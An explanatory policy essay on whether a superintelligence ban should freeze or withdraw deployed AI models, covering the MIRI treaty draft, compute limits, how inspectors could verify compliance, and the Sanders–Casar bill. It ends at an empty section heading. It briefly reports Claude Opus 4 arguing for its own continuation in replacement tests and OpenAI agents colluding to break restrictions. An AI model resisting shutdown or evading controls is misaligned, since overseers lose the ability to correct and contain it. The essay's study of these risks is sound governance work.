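# Freezing or withdrawing today's AI models under a ban on superintelligence

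## What it means to freeze a deployed model or to withdraw it

Proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, mostly concern what companies may build next. A law or treaty that imposes a ban must also settle what happens to the models companies have already built. The public uses frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, to answer questions, and firms use them in their software for commercial work. These models will be in use when a ban takes effect. Legislators can let them keep running at their present ability or order the companies to switch them off.

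Suppose a mid-sized insurer uses a frontier model to assess claims. The insurer has no copy of the model. Its software sends each claim's documents through an API, a paid interface to a model that another company runs, and receives a draft assessment for a clerk to check. If a ban freezes existing models, the insurer can keep processing claims this way, but in three years the model will be no better than it is today. If the ban withdraws existing models from the market, the software's requests will fail once the ban takes effect, and claims will wait until the insurer hires more clerks or finds a weaker tool.

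A freeze lets models already deployed keep running but forbids making them, or their successors, more capable. Under a freeze, the insurer's software keeps working. A freeze is a form of grandfathering, which exempts what already exists from a rule that applies to anything new. A withdrawal, which leads to the error message, requires a provider to stop offering a deployed model, whether or not the provider must also destroy it.

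A model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run it. The training material for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, included public internet text, data from partner firms and information from users and paid trainers, according to OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.5*. Post-training is further training, after the main run, that shapes a model's behaviour and can add ability. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. A freeze is possible because a law can forbid training while permitting inference.

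The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Developers can write their own harness or rent one. In September 2026 OpenAI opened a public test of its Agents API. According to OpenAI's release notes, the API supplies a ready-made harness that manages long sessions and recovers from failures, while customers connect their own tools.

### What a freeze has to fix

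The simplest freeze would fix only the model's weights. Even that is complicated, because providers alter models in service without changing their names. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a running copy of the company's announcements, records two examples. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick-answering version, to make its replies easier to read. On 29 October it made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering, though only for some subscription plans. Neither change looks dangerous, but an update like these can come from more post-training, which changes the weights, or from new standing instructions placed ahead of each request, which don't. A customer such as the insurer can't easily tell which.

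A flat ban on changing the weights would be easy to write and fairly easy to check. A regulator could keep a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number. But the ban would also block some safety fixes. The protections on the GPT-5.6 models are partly trained into the models and partly provided by live checks and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The company could go on improving the live checks, but it could not retrain a model that turned out to help with, say, poison synthesis. An exemption for safety fixes would allow that retraining, but it could also let through training that improves the model's skills, since post-training for safety and for skill uses much the same methods. The law would have to name someone to test the model before and after each fix.

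A model can also become more capable while its weights stay fixed. A better harness, more tools or more inference per request can let it finish tasks it used to fail. OpenAI already sells different amounts of inference in ChatGPT, where GPT-6 Sol powers four settings, from Instant to Extra High, that differ in how long the model works before answering. More inference can also improve dangerous skills. On ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark that researchers at UC Berkeley created with OpenAI and other laboratories, OpenAI reports strong gains for all three GPT-5.6 models as it increased their reasoning. A freeze could cap the computation behind each answer, and providers already have the means to do this, since they meter use by plan and by week. A determined customer might get round the cap by splitting a task into many requests. Freezing the harness looks harder still, because much of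 it belongs to customers, and a rule that froze the tools attached to a model would restrict changes to the insurer's own claims software.

A freeze could also limit how widely a model is used. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the API price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent, and it offered GPT-5.6 Sol at up to two and a half times the standard speed. A price cut doesn't change a model's weights, but it can greatly increase the model's use. Whether a freeze should limit use depends on the danger its drafters have in mind. If they fear that one malicious user will extract a weapon recipe, another million people asking for help with homework adds little to the risk. The amount of use matters much more if the fear is of large numbers of AI agents acting together, or of an economy that can no longer do without the product.

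OpenAI is carrying out something like a small-scale freeze for its own reasons. Some customers pay to fine-tune its models, which means giving them a round of post-training on the customer's own data. From 6 January 2027, no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job on the self-serve platform, but fine-tuned models that exist by then will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on. The rule is easy to enforce because it forbids only one act, starting a training job, on machines that OpenAI runs, whereas a government would have to police machines that belong to others.

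### What a withdrawal has to end

A model can have several sellers. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service and sets out its own retirement calendar for them in *Model retirements*, so an order to stop sales that is addressed only to the developer might not affect the insurer's supply. The industry also uses "shutdown" loosely. OpenAI notes on its page of shutdown dates that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model afterwards. A legal withdrawal would need to end that exception or require a license for it.

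A company that takes a model off the market can still use it for its own research, including research towards the next model. This internal use is arguably what matters most for a law aimed at superintelligence, and it is the hardest use for outsiders to see.

The weights can be deleted or sealed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to bring old models back and let researchers study them. Haggstrom's reply, *On model weight preservation*, considers an AI with dangerous abilities in biological weapons or cyberattack that its developer has had to shut down in a hurry. He argues that if the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights may be unacceptably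 reckless, since a thief could steal them or the AI could copy itself out. His argument concerns emergencies and is weaker for a model that millions of people used for a year without disaster. Still, somebody could restart a forbidden model from sealed weights without repeating the training. Deletion prevents this, but it also makes a mistaken order impossible to reverse. Neither a freeze nor a withdrawal can recall weights that a developer has already published for download, because the copies are on machines the developer does not control.

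Drafters must also decide how much notice to give. Users want a long notice period, but that would prolong whatever danger prompted the order. Models may also resist being withdrawn. In fictional test scenarios that Anthropic ran, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when faced with replacement, and took what the company calls concerning misaligned actions when the test left it no other option. Although these tests were contrived, Anthropic counts shutdown-avoidant behaviour among the safety risks of retiring models, and a mass withdrawal would mean many retirements at once.

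### Options in between

A phase-out is a withdrawal on a published timetable. OpenAI already does a version of this voluntarily for business customers. Under its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, workspaces that depend on an earlier model can switch it back on for a limited transition period. A law could also phase models out by type of use, for example by ending entertainment uses early and hospital uses late.

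Legislators could instead order a return to an earlier and weaker model. ChatGPT already does this automatically to subscribers on its $200 plan, who drop to GPT-5.6 at a medium setting when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. Applying such a rule to everyone would keep the insurer's software working, perhaps with more errors for the clerk to catch. Legislators would have to decide how far back to go, and the older model must still exist in usable form. Providers constantly retire old models, so fewer will be available over time unless providers preserve the weights and can find the computers to run them again.

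Under licensed use, a model would no longer be on general sale, but approved users could still use it for named purposes. A commercial example is GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI began rolling out on 30 October 2026 for life sciences work. Both the organisation and the individual user need approval, and approval for the sister product, Rosalind Discovery, does not cover it. OpenAI decides who qualifies, but under a prohibition a public authority presumably would, and it would face pressure to approve more users.

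A law could combine these options by licensing a model for medical research and giving all other users a year to switch to its predecessor.

### Retirement as providers already practise it

AI companies routinely switch off models. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April to paying users of ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and would offer API access once it had added cybersecurity guardrails. Less than six months later, on 14 October, OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex. API access did not change, so companies whose software called GPT-5.5 were unaffected. In mid-November the model was still not on OpenAI's list of models awaiting shutdown.

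The notice OpenAI gives before withdrawing a model varies widely. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* reported that in ChatGPT, the older o3 model got 90 days and GPT-4.5 only 30. For the API, OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, at least three for specialised variants and sometimes as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster withdrawal. GPT-5 gets exactly six months, to 11 December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 get three, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, which seems to fall short of the six months promised for generally available models.

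Companies retire old models because running them costs money and takes up computers that could be used for new ones. Anthropic, which retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves.

Routine retirement has drawbacks for users. Anthropic concedes that some people find a particular model more useful or compelling than its more capable successor. But users do have a successor to switch to. OpenAI recommends a replacement for every model on its shutdown list, and in effect advises customers to run typical requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. For the insurer, the switch may take its programmers a few weeks and lead to better assessments.

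If a prohibition forced providers to withdraw a model, the replacement column would be blank or list something weaker, and the insurer could not turn to a rival provider if the order bound all of them on the same day. A company chooses a routine retirement to free its computers for a product it would rather sell, but in a forced withdrawal it would lose sales that nothing replaces. Routine retirements therefore show that providers know how to switch models off in an orderly way, but they provide little evidence of how much a forced withdrawal would hurt.

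The harm done by a withdrawal would depend partly on which models the law covered. OpenAI directs customers who still call GPT-4o to GPT-6 Luna, and in the GPT-5.6 family, Luna was the fastest and cheapest model. That suggests a fair amount of paid work does not need a flagship model, so withdrawing only the most capable models might not disrupt it.

### Four questions for comparing the rules

The same four questions apply to a draft treaty, a model withdrawn from sale, and an old power station that a new pollution law must address.

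1. What danger remains once the rule is in force? A frozen model is still open to misuse, and its ability may still rise through better harnesses and more inference. After a withdrawal the danger lies in stored weights, in the developer's private use and in whatever the law failed to cover.
2. Who is hurt, and how badly? The insurer can probably hire clerks. A small firm built entirely on one model may have nothing to fall back on, and for some users the loss will be a mild annoyance.
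3. What do the companies then want? A freeze leaves them with income from a product they may not improve, which gives them both the means and a motive to press for a looser rule. A withdrawal takes income away and may leave them wanting repeal all the more.
4. How can anyone check compliance? Every customer can see that an API has stopped answering. Nobody outside the building can see a copied file or a model at work on internal research. A hash can show that the weights have not changed, but it reveals nothing about the harness or the amount of inference.

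## What the draft treaties do with models already in use

One of the most detailed proposals to ban superintelligence by treaty would leave today's models running. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) in November 2025. The agreement's fifteen articles would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict AI training, some AI research and the chips that both need. No article orders a company to stop offering a model that exists when the agreement takes effect, so the insurer could keep sending its claims to the model it already uses.

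### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. It forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. A run above 10^22 needs advance notice and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that it uses only methods on an approved list. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement repeats all three numbers.

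The ceiling on new training is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. Nobody could lawfully train such a model again, except under a few carve-outs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. At least at first, the models already in service would therefore be better than any new model that could lawfully be trained, and a company that lost one could not replace it. OpenAI would presumably stop retiring models after a few months. Training methods may improve before the agreement starts, so that a 10^24 FLOP run produces a better model than it does today, but the ban on research into such methods should slow further gains.

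Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, whatever its purpose. OpenAI could therefore retrain GPT-5.5 to refuse questions about poisons. It would need the inspectors' approval if the run exceeded 10^22 FLOP, but would not have to tell anyone about a smaller run. The draft limits the size of each run rather than distinguishing safety training from skills training. Size is easier to check than purpose, but this approach also lets a company use its allowance to make the model more capable. Article IV sets no total for successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could refuse a fourth or fifth large run, but they would never review runs under 10^22 FLOP.

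The draft does even less about improvements that don't change a model's weights. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting, and no article limits the harness or the amount of inference used to produce an answer. In their commentary on Article XIII, Scher and colleagues suggest that a new prompting method might make an old AI perform much better on an important test, and they want the agreement's technical body to watch for this. But the body can demand tests only of models that companies have trained or retrained under the agreement, which leaves out any model unchanged since before the agreement. The draft also doesn't expressly allow the body to order an existing model shut off because it turns out to be more dangerous than people thought. The United States and China, as the initial members of the Executive Council, could amend the agreement to add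 that power if both agreed.

Article VII comes closest to a withdrawal order, but it applies to chips. If the technical body decides its checks can't give enough assurance that hardware isn't doing forbidden work, the owner must power it off and inspectors must keep verifying that it stays off. The insurer's service would then stop working, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the model.

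The draft also restricts countries' access to AI. A country that leaves the agreement must give up or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips during a twelve-month notice period. Countries that never join can't buy AI chips from members. They could still rent them remotely, although Scher and colleagues mention that members could cut off this access too, along with access to models through APIs.

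### Why the drafters let the models run

Scher and colleagues describe the agreement as "preserving access to current, safe AI applications", and they defend this partly on grounds of cost. They call the permissive design an attempt to balance political viability against effectiveness, and they want the world to keep the benefits of chips that do harmless work. Being allowed to keep AI chips under supervision is also a reason to join, since outsiders may not acquire them. Scher and colleagues think a ban on using models whose weights are already public would be unworkable. They think people can feasibly be stopped from making large modifications to these models, which is the purpose of the 10^23 limit.

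None of this would justify leaving a dangerous model in service, so the argument depends mostly on how dangerous existing models are. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. They say that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would need more invasive measures to control inference as well as training. The draft contains few such measures. The label "safe" therefore reflects the drafters' judgement of the models of mid-2025, and no model has to pass a test to receive it.

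The exemption, however, depends on when a model was trained. A model trained the week before the agreement takes effect would qualify, no matter how capable it was. This gives developers a reason to finish their largest runs while the treaty is still under negotiation, and those runs would most weaken the drafters' case for leaving inference alone. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring gets harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer capabilities advance before an agreement. Setting the cut-off date earlier than the agreement itself would be one way to remove the incentive, but they don't propose this.

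### How other proposals treat existing models

A companion draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a ban. It has the same limits of 10^24 and 10^23 FLOP and also counts training an older model as post-training. The main differences are that a council of fifteen countries replaces the American and Chinese pair, and that a reported run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead if the new agency has not replied within 30 days or asked for more time. A provider that wanted to repair a frozen model would probably find this version easier to work under.

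In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a shutdown of all large computer clusters and a ceiling on training that would fall over time. The shutdown would also have ended most AI service, because providers need large clusters to serve millions of users. He didn't say what should happen to a finished model small enough to run elsewhere. The later treaty on his book's website is much milder on large clusters, which it allows to keep operating under inspection.

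Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a middle course in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap both training and inference, whereas the MIRI draft does not cap inference. The inference cap would let an existing model stay in use but might slow it down or limit how many copies could work at once. How much users lost would depend on what the regulator counted as one system. A single conversation uses little computation, but a thousand agents working together on one project could use a great deal.

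In their May 2023 statement *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI's leaders proposed international inspections for systems above a high capability threshold. They excluded existing systems because they considered the risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. The best public model at the time was GPT-4.

The exempt models would be much newer under *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this scenario in July 2026 to describe what it thinks should happen. Governments delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". According to a summary by the Japanese trade site ITmedia, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause development of new models, while inference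 on existing ones continues. From 2030 to 2035, a consortium of most of the world's countries limits AI to the level of top human experts and gradually widens its use.

In this plan the freeze is a short stage on the way to better models, so the insurer would not be stuck for long with an ageing one, and the companies would have something to wait for. In Axios' *First look*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so existing providers would presumably keep control of the products they sell. But "existing models" means the models of 2029. The group forecasts that without a deal superintelligence would arrive in about 2030, so the models left running would be perhaps a year short of it. MIRI would permit inference because the models can't do much to advance superintelligence research, and that reason would be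 very hard to defend for the 2029 models.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when such an agreement should be relaxed. Finke assumes a cap on training compute like MIRI's and considers it likely, without arguing for it, that systems at least as powerful as today's could still be deployed without restriction. Harm from these systems would give some indication of whether it was safe to relax the rules, and a full withdrawal would remove that evidence. One repository recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Finke regards a lack of incidents as weak evidence of safety, since stronger models could be dangerous even if older ones were harmless, and notes that opponents of relaxation could stage incidents.

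Finke is more worried about the companies. Those with money at stake in frontier AI would work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing the agreement, whatever its purpose. If the agreement had a fixed expiry date, developers who expected it to lapse could spend the remaining time preparing to resume, and the renewal vote would be an obvious time to lobby. Finke still recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could add two years or end the agreement. Providers that had kept their customers and data centres through a freeze would be well placed to restart at that point. MIRI's draft has no expiry date but requires a review conference every three years.

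### How inspectors could tell inference from training

Where inference is permitted, large clusters stay powered and staffed, and the same chips can train a model. Suppose a provider runs its models on a site with 200,000 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and in practice achieves 40 per cent of that, so together they perform about 8×10^19 operations a second. If the provider used the whole site for training, it would pass the 10^24 limit in about three and a half hours.

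Scher and colleagues assume a higher speed, about 10^15 useful operations a second for an H100 (Nvidia's widely used AI chip), using lower-precision arithmetic and with chips in use half the time. At that speed, 100,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in a tenth of a day. The table applies both assumptions to the site with 200,000 chips. Its last row is for a run of fifty times 10^25 FLOP. MIRI says about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

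| Size of training run | At 4×10^14 useful operations per chip per second | At 10^15, as Scher and colleagues assume |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | 2 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 10^23 FLOP (limit for post-training) | 21 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (limit for new training) | 3.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 72 days | 29 days |

The short times show how quickly a provider could break the rules. They are not estimates of breakout time, which here means how long a rule-breaker would need to build a superintelligence. Dozens of models had passed 10^24 FLOP by 2025 without becoming superintelligent, and nobody knows how much training would be enough. A serious attempt would also need data and working code, and would probably include several failed runs. The bottom row is a better guide to how long other countries would have to notice and respond, but it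 still depends on a guess about the size of run required.

Customers would notice if the whole site stopped serving them for 72 days. A provider that wanted to hide its training could divert a tenth of the chips and keep the service going on the rest. The largest run in the table would then take about two years, but a run of 10^24 would take only 35 hours. Inspectors who visited once a month would have a fair chance of catching the large run, because they would visit many times while it was under way, but almost no chance of catching the small one.

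Better algorithms would shorten all these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a result that now takes 72 days would take less than three days. This expected progress is their main reason for proposing to ban research into more efficient training, though they admit that such a ban is controversial and normally a bad idea.

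To make inspection possible, the draft treaty requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Large data centres can stay where they are and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as most cloud customers already do. The largest sites are the easiest to find, because a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city. Under the schedule in the appendix, monitoring of clusters above 10,000 chips begins on the first day, with the service still running. The schedule allows two years for the smallest clusters, whereas Article V gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate everything above the threshold. The longer period may not matter much, since 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

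Once the chips are in known places, inspectors can limit how they are used. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while answering a request, called inference, needs far less traffic between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, slow cables between the chips would therefore allow inference but prevent large-scale training. The technical body could also limit the speed of the chips, measure their power use and heat, and install cameras. Operators would declare what work the chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of it to check the declaration.

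Slow cables seem to me the most promising of these measures, because they prevent the offence rather than relying on someone to detect it. They would stop working if someone found a good way to train over slow connections, so the draft bans research into such methods. Post-training is harder to separate from inference. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which is inference, and training then adjusts its weights according to the results. Ordinary inference can also produce text for a later training run somewhere else. A site could therefore do much of the work of making a stronger model while appearing to serve customers.

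Rerunning a provider's work also raises a privacy problem. To repeat one of the insurer's requests exactly, inspectors would need the claim documents, which might include medical records. Scher and colleagues want the methods to be secure and no broader than necessary, but they leave the details to later work.

Much of the technology is also unfinished. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably get round today's remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to be on site continuously or the chips would have to stay off until better monitoring existed. They cite Aarne, Fist and Withers, who estimated in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that ideal monitoring mechanisms built into chips would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months. They hope owners could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips. Until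 then, a freeze would depend on a large corps of inspectors that both Washington and Beijing trusted. If the coalition could not assemble one in time, the power-off clause would shut down some services on the first day of a freeze that was supposed to leave them running.

### What withdrawal would add if the chips survived

If the treaty ordered providers to withdraw their models but left the chips in place, the times in the table would not change, because they depend only on the chips. A government breaking out of the treaty would have to restart the site and bring back its staff, which might add days or weeks. If the developers had sealed the weights instead of deleting them, the government could also start from a frontier model and would pass the post-training limit in 21 minutes.

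Withdrawal would make inspection simpler. An idle data centre uses little power, so high power consumption would be suspicious, and foreign governments could look for it by satellite without seeing users' data. But this works only if the data centre has no other lawful use. The MIRI draft encourages specialised AI for work such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis. If operators switched the chips to that work after withdrawing the chatbots, inspectors would again have to distinguish permitted computing from forbidden training.

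The stronger argument for withdrawal is that it would make inspection easier. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. A withdrawal that also covered the developer's own use would spare inspectors most of that harder task. The drafters thought the task was manageable for the models of August 2025. But the more a model can contribute to AI research, the greater the advantage of withdrawal over a freeze, even if everyone obeys the training limits.

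Governments would have to get rid of the chips to lengthen breakout time substantially. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries decommissioned both the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a rule-breaker might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because they think monitoring can work and the extra time is not clearly worth shutting off all AI chips. Someone with less faith in the inspectors could reasonably disagree, but they would be arguing for destroying hardware, which withdrawing models does not do.

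Withdrawing the models might slowly reduce the number of AI chips, because chips typically last only a few years and providers with no service to sell would have little reason to replace them. Under a freeze, customers would keep paying for new chips, and a popular service would need more of them each year. The MIRI draft allows the Executive Council to cap annual production at a level that covers replacement and modest growth, but does not require a cap. Without one, a provider that doubled its chips to serve more customers would also cut the 72 days to 36.

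## The American ban bill and the EU AI Act

No government has adopted any of the treaty drafts, but on 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 (S. 5493) in the US Congress. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The European Union's AI Act, already in force, does not ban superintelligence, but it allows the European Commission to have a model taken off the market.

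### How the bill defines superintelligence

The definition matters for existing models because the bill bans deploying superintelligence as well as building it. On 3 September, three weeks before the bill appeared, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence in a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as AI that shows, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A prosecutor could have argued that some models on sale already met this test, because a frontier model matches most people at translation, programming and exam questions, and the summary didn't specify which humans to compare it with. The sponsors may not have intended to go so far. A press release from Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described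 the target as systems that surpass human intelligence.

By 23 September the sponsors had settled on the narrower version. Their release that day, preserved in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. A model that equals a competent professional in most fields and beats one in a few would fall outside this definition. The definition is still open to dispute because the release contains no list of domains and no method for counting them.

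The release also drops the words about easy modification. If the bill drops them too, providers of frozen models will benefit considerably. Under the earlier wording, a company could not have defended a model by saying its current harness limited it, if a better harness or a little post-training would make it superintelligent. That wording addressed one of the main weaknesses of a freeze, but it would also have made a product's legality depend on what somebody might later do to it, and no test can rule out every possible modification.

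Both versions contain a second test, which covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, even if it is not better than people at most things.

### What the pause would stop

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Until then, according to The Standard, the House bill would forbid anyone to train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or to deploy one that was still unreleased.

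The threshold is low enough to cover products already on sale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that GPT-4, a 2023 model, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train. The ban on deployment reportedly applies only to unreleased systems. If it also banned the use of released ones, it would shut down most of the leading chatbots. As reported, the pause would freeze released models by forbidding updates but letting them keep running. This is stricter than MIRI's treaty draft, which would allow post-training runs of up to 10^23 FLOP.

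The insurer could therefore keep sending its claims to the same model. OpenAI could not retrain that model to write more readable replies, and a customer that had fine-tuned a covered model could not fine-tune it again on newer data. The pause might also cover the insurer's own claims software, because an AI "system" usually means more than the model inside it.

A ban on all modification also hinders safety work. Sanders and Casar want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, but removing a capability from a finished model generally requires retraining it, which the pause forbids. The department also would not be fully operational for much of the pause. The sponsors' summary mentions no exemption for safety fixes.

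The pause also has no reported end date. Setting up a new cabinet department could easily take years, because it needs a secretary, specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, and rules that can survive a challenge in court. "Fully staffed" is also an odd test, since large departments nearly always have vacancies. A president who disliked the department and left its posts empty would prolong the pause.

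Developers could meanwhile keep training new models below 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3×10^24, would have been legal. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, then in three years a run just under the limit would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7×10^26 operations today. New small models could overtake the frozen large ones, which would suit the insurer but undermine the pause. The bill would have the secretary adjust the threshold every year, which could help, but only after a secretary took office.

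### Whether the bill could take ChatGPT away

"No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said when he and Sanders presented the bill, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. This seems right about the pause, but other parts of the bill could still take a released model off the market.

Stan reports that once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Because the requirement covers selling, it would apply to old products as well as new ones, and a provider refused a charter would have to withdraw its models. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that new models would also need federal approval before release. Models already released may not need this approval to stay on sale, since they have passed that stage, but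 updated versions might. The published accounts give no rule for when an update is large enough to require a new application.

The bill's ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" is a greater threat to existing models. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI* adds evading shutdown commands and making unauthorised cyberattacks, and reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, deploying, owning or funding a system with such traits. A ban on ownership would rule out even keeping the weights in secure storage.

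The bill's sponsors themselves argue that AI already does several of these things. In the September releases they cite models that got round restrictions to hack into computers, created new viruses and automated research into smarter AI. Their main example is from July 2026, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Those agents were being tested, with fewer safeguards than the models the public uses. But the bill reportedly refers to a system's capacity, and safeguards placed around a model don't remove the capacity from its weights. The deception criterion is even easier to meet, since most chatbots can write a convincing lie if asked. Read literally, the clause could ban much of the AI now on sale.

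Congress probably doesn't intend that, and the reports differ on how strict the clause is. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these traits, but Stan writes that the official section-by-section summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. A warning sign would lead to an inspection, while a ban would require the provider to shut the model down or risk prosecution, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

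The department could also order that a single potentially dangerous model be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. For the insurer, disconnection would have the same effect as a withdrawal. Companies that broke the law could have to surrender their technology to the government for destruction, Scripps News reports.

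Tom's Guide concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That is a fair reading, but Casar promised more. His promise would hold when the law took effect only if regulators read the precursor clause narrowly, and after that it would depend on how the department used its powers. The sponsors could strengthen it by adding a sentence that lets a released model keep running unless the department finds a specific danger in it.

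### Objections to the bill and its prospects

Critics have mostly attacked the limits on new models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was needed. He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Under such a pause, the insurer's foreign competitors could adopt better models each year while the insurer kept its old one. The bill would have the new department and the State Department seek agreements abroad, but the pause would take effect even without them.

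The Trump administration objects to the whole approach. It sees AI as a race with China, and The Standard notes that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. However, several current employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have endorsed the bill.

Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, complains instead that public discussion fails to distinguish between a temporary pause, a new regulator and a permanent ban. Only the pause would freeze existing models. If Congress passed only the permanent ban, companies could keep improving the models they sell until one met the definition of superintelligence.

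Both bills are still in committee, the Senate version in Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House version in Oversight and Government Reform. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won Congress. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original co-sponsor, urged them to act on the first day. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They could use the new draft to settle what happens to released models, though Trump could veto whatever passes.

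Two narrower bipartisan bills would leave existing models in use. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful models, which would make a later withdrawal order easier to carry out. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Under its 22 July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), licensed outside bodies would review whether the largest developers' safety plans are adequate. Both bills, like the EU's law, would let a model stay on sale until someone finds a reason to stop it.

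### The EU's later deadline for older models

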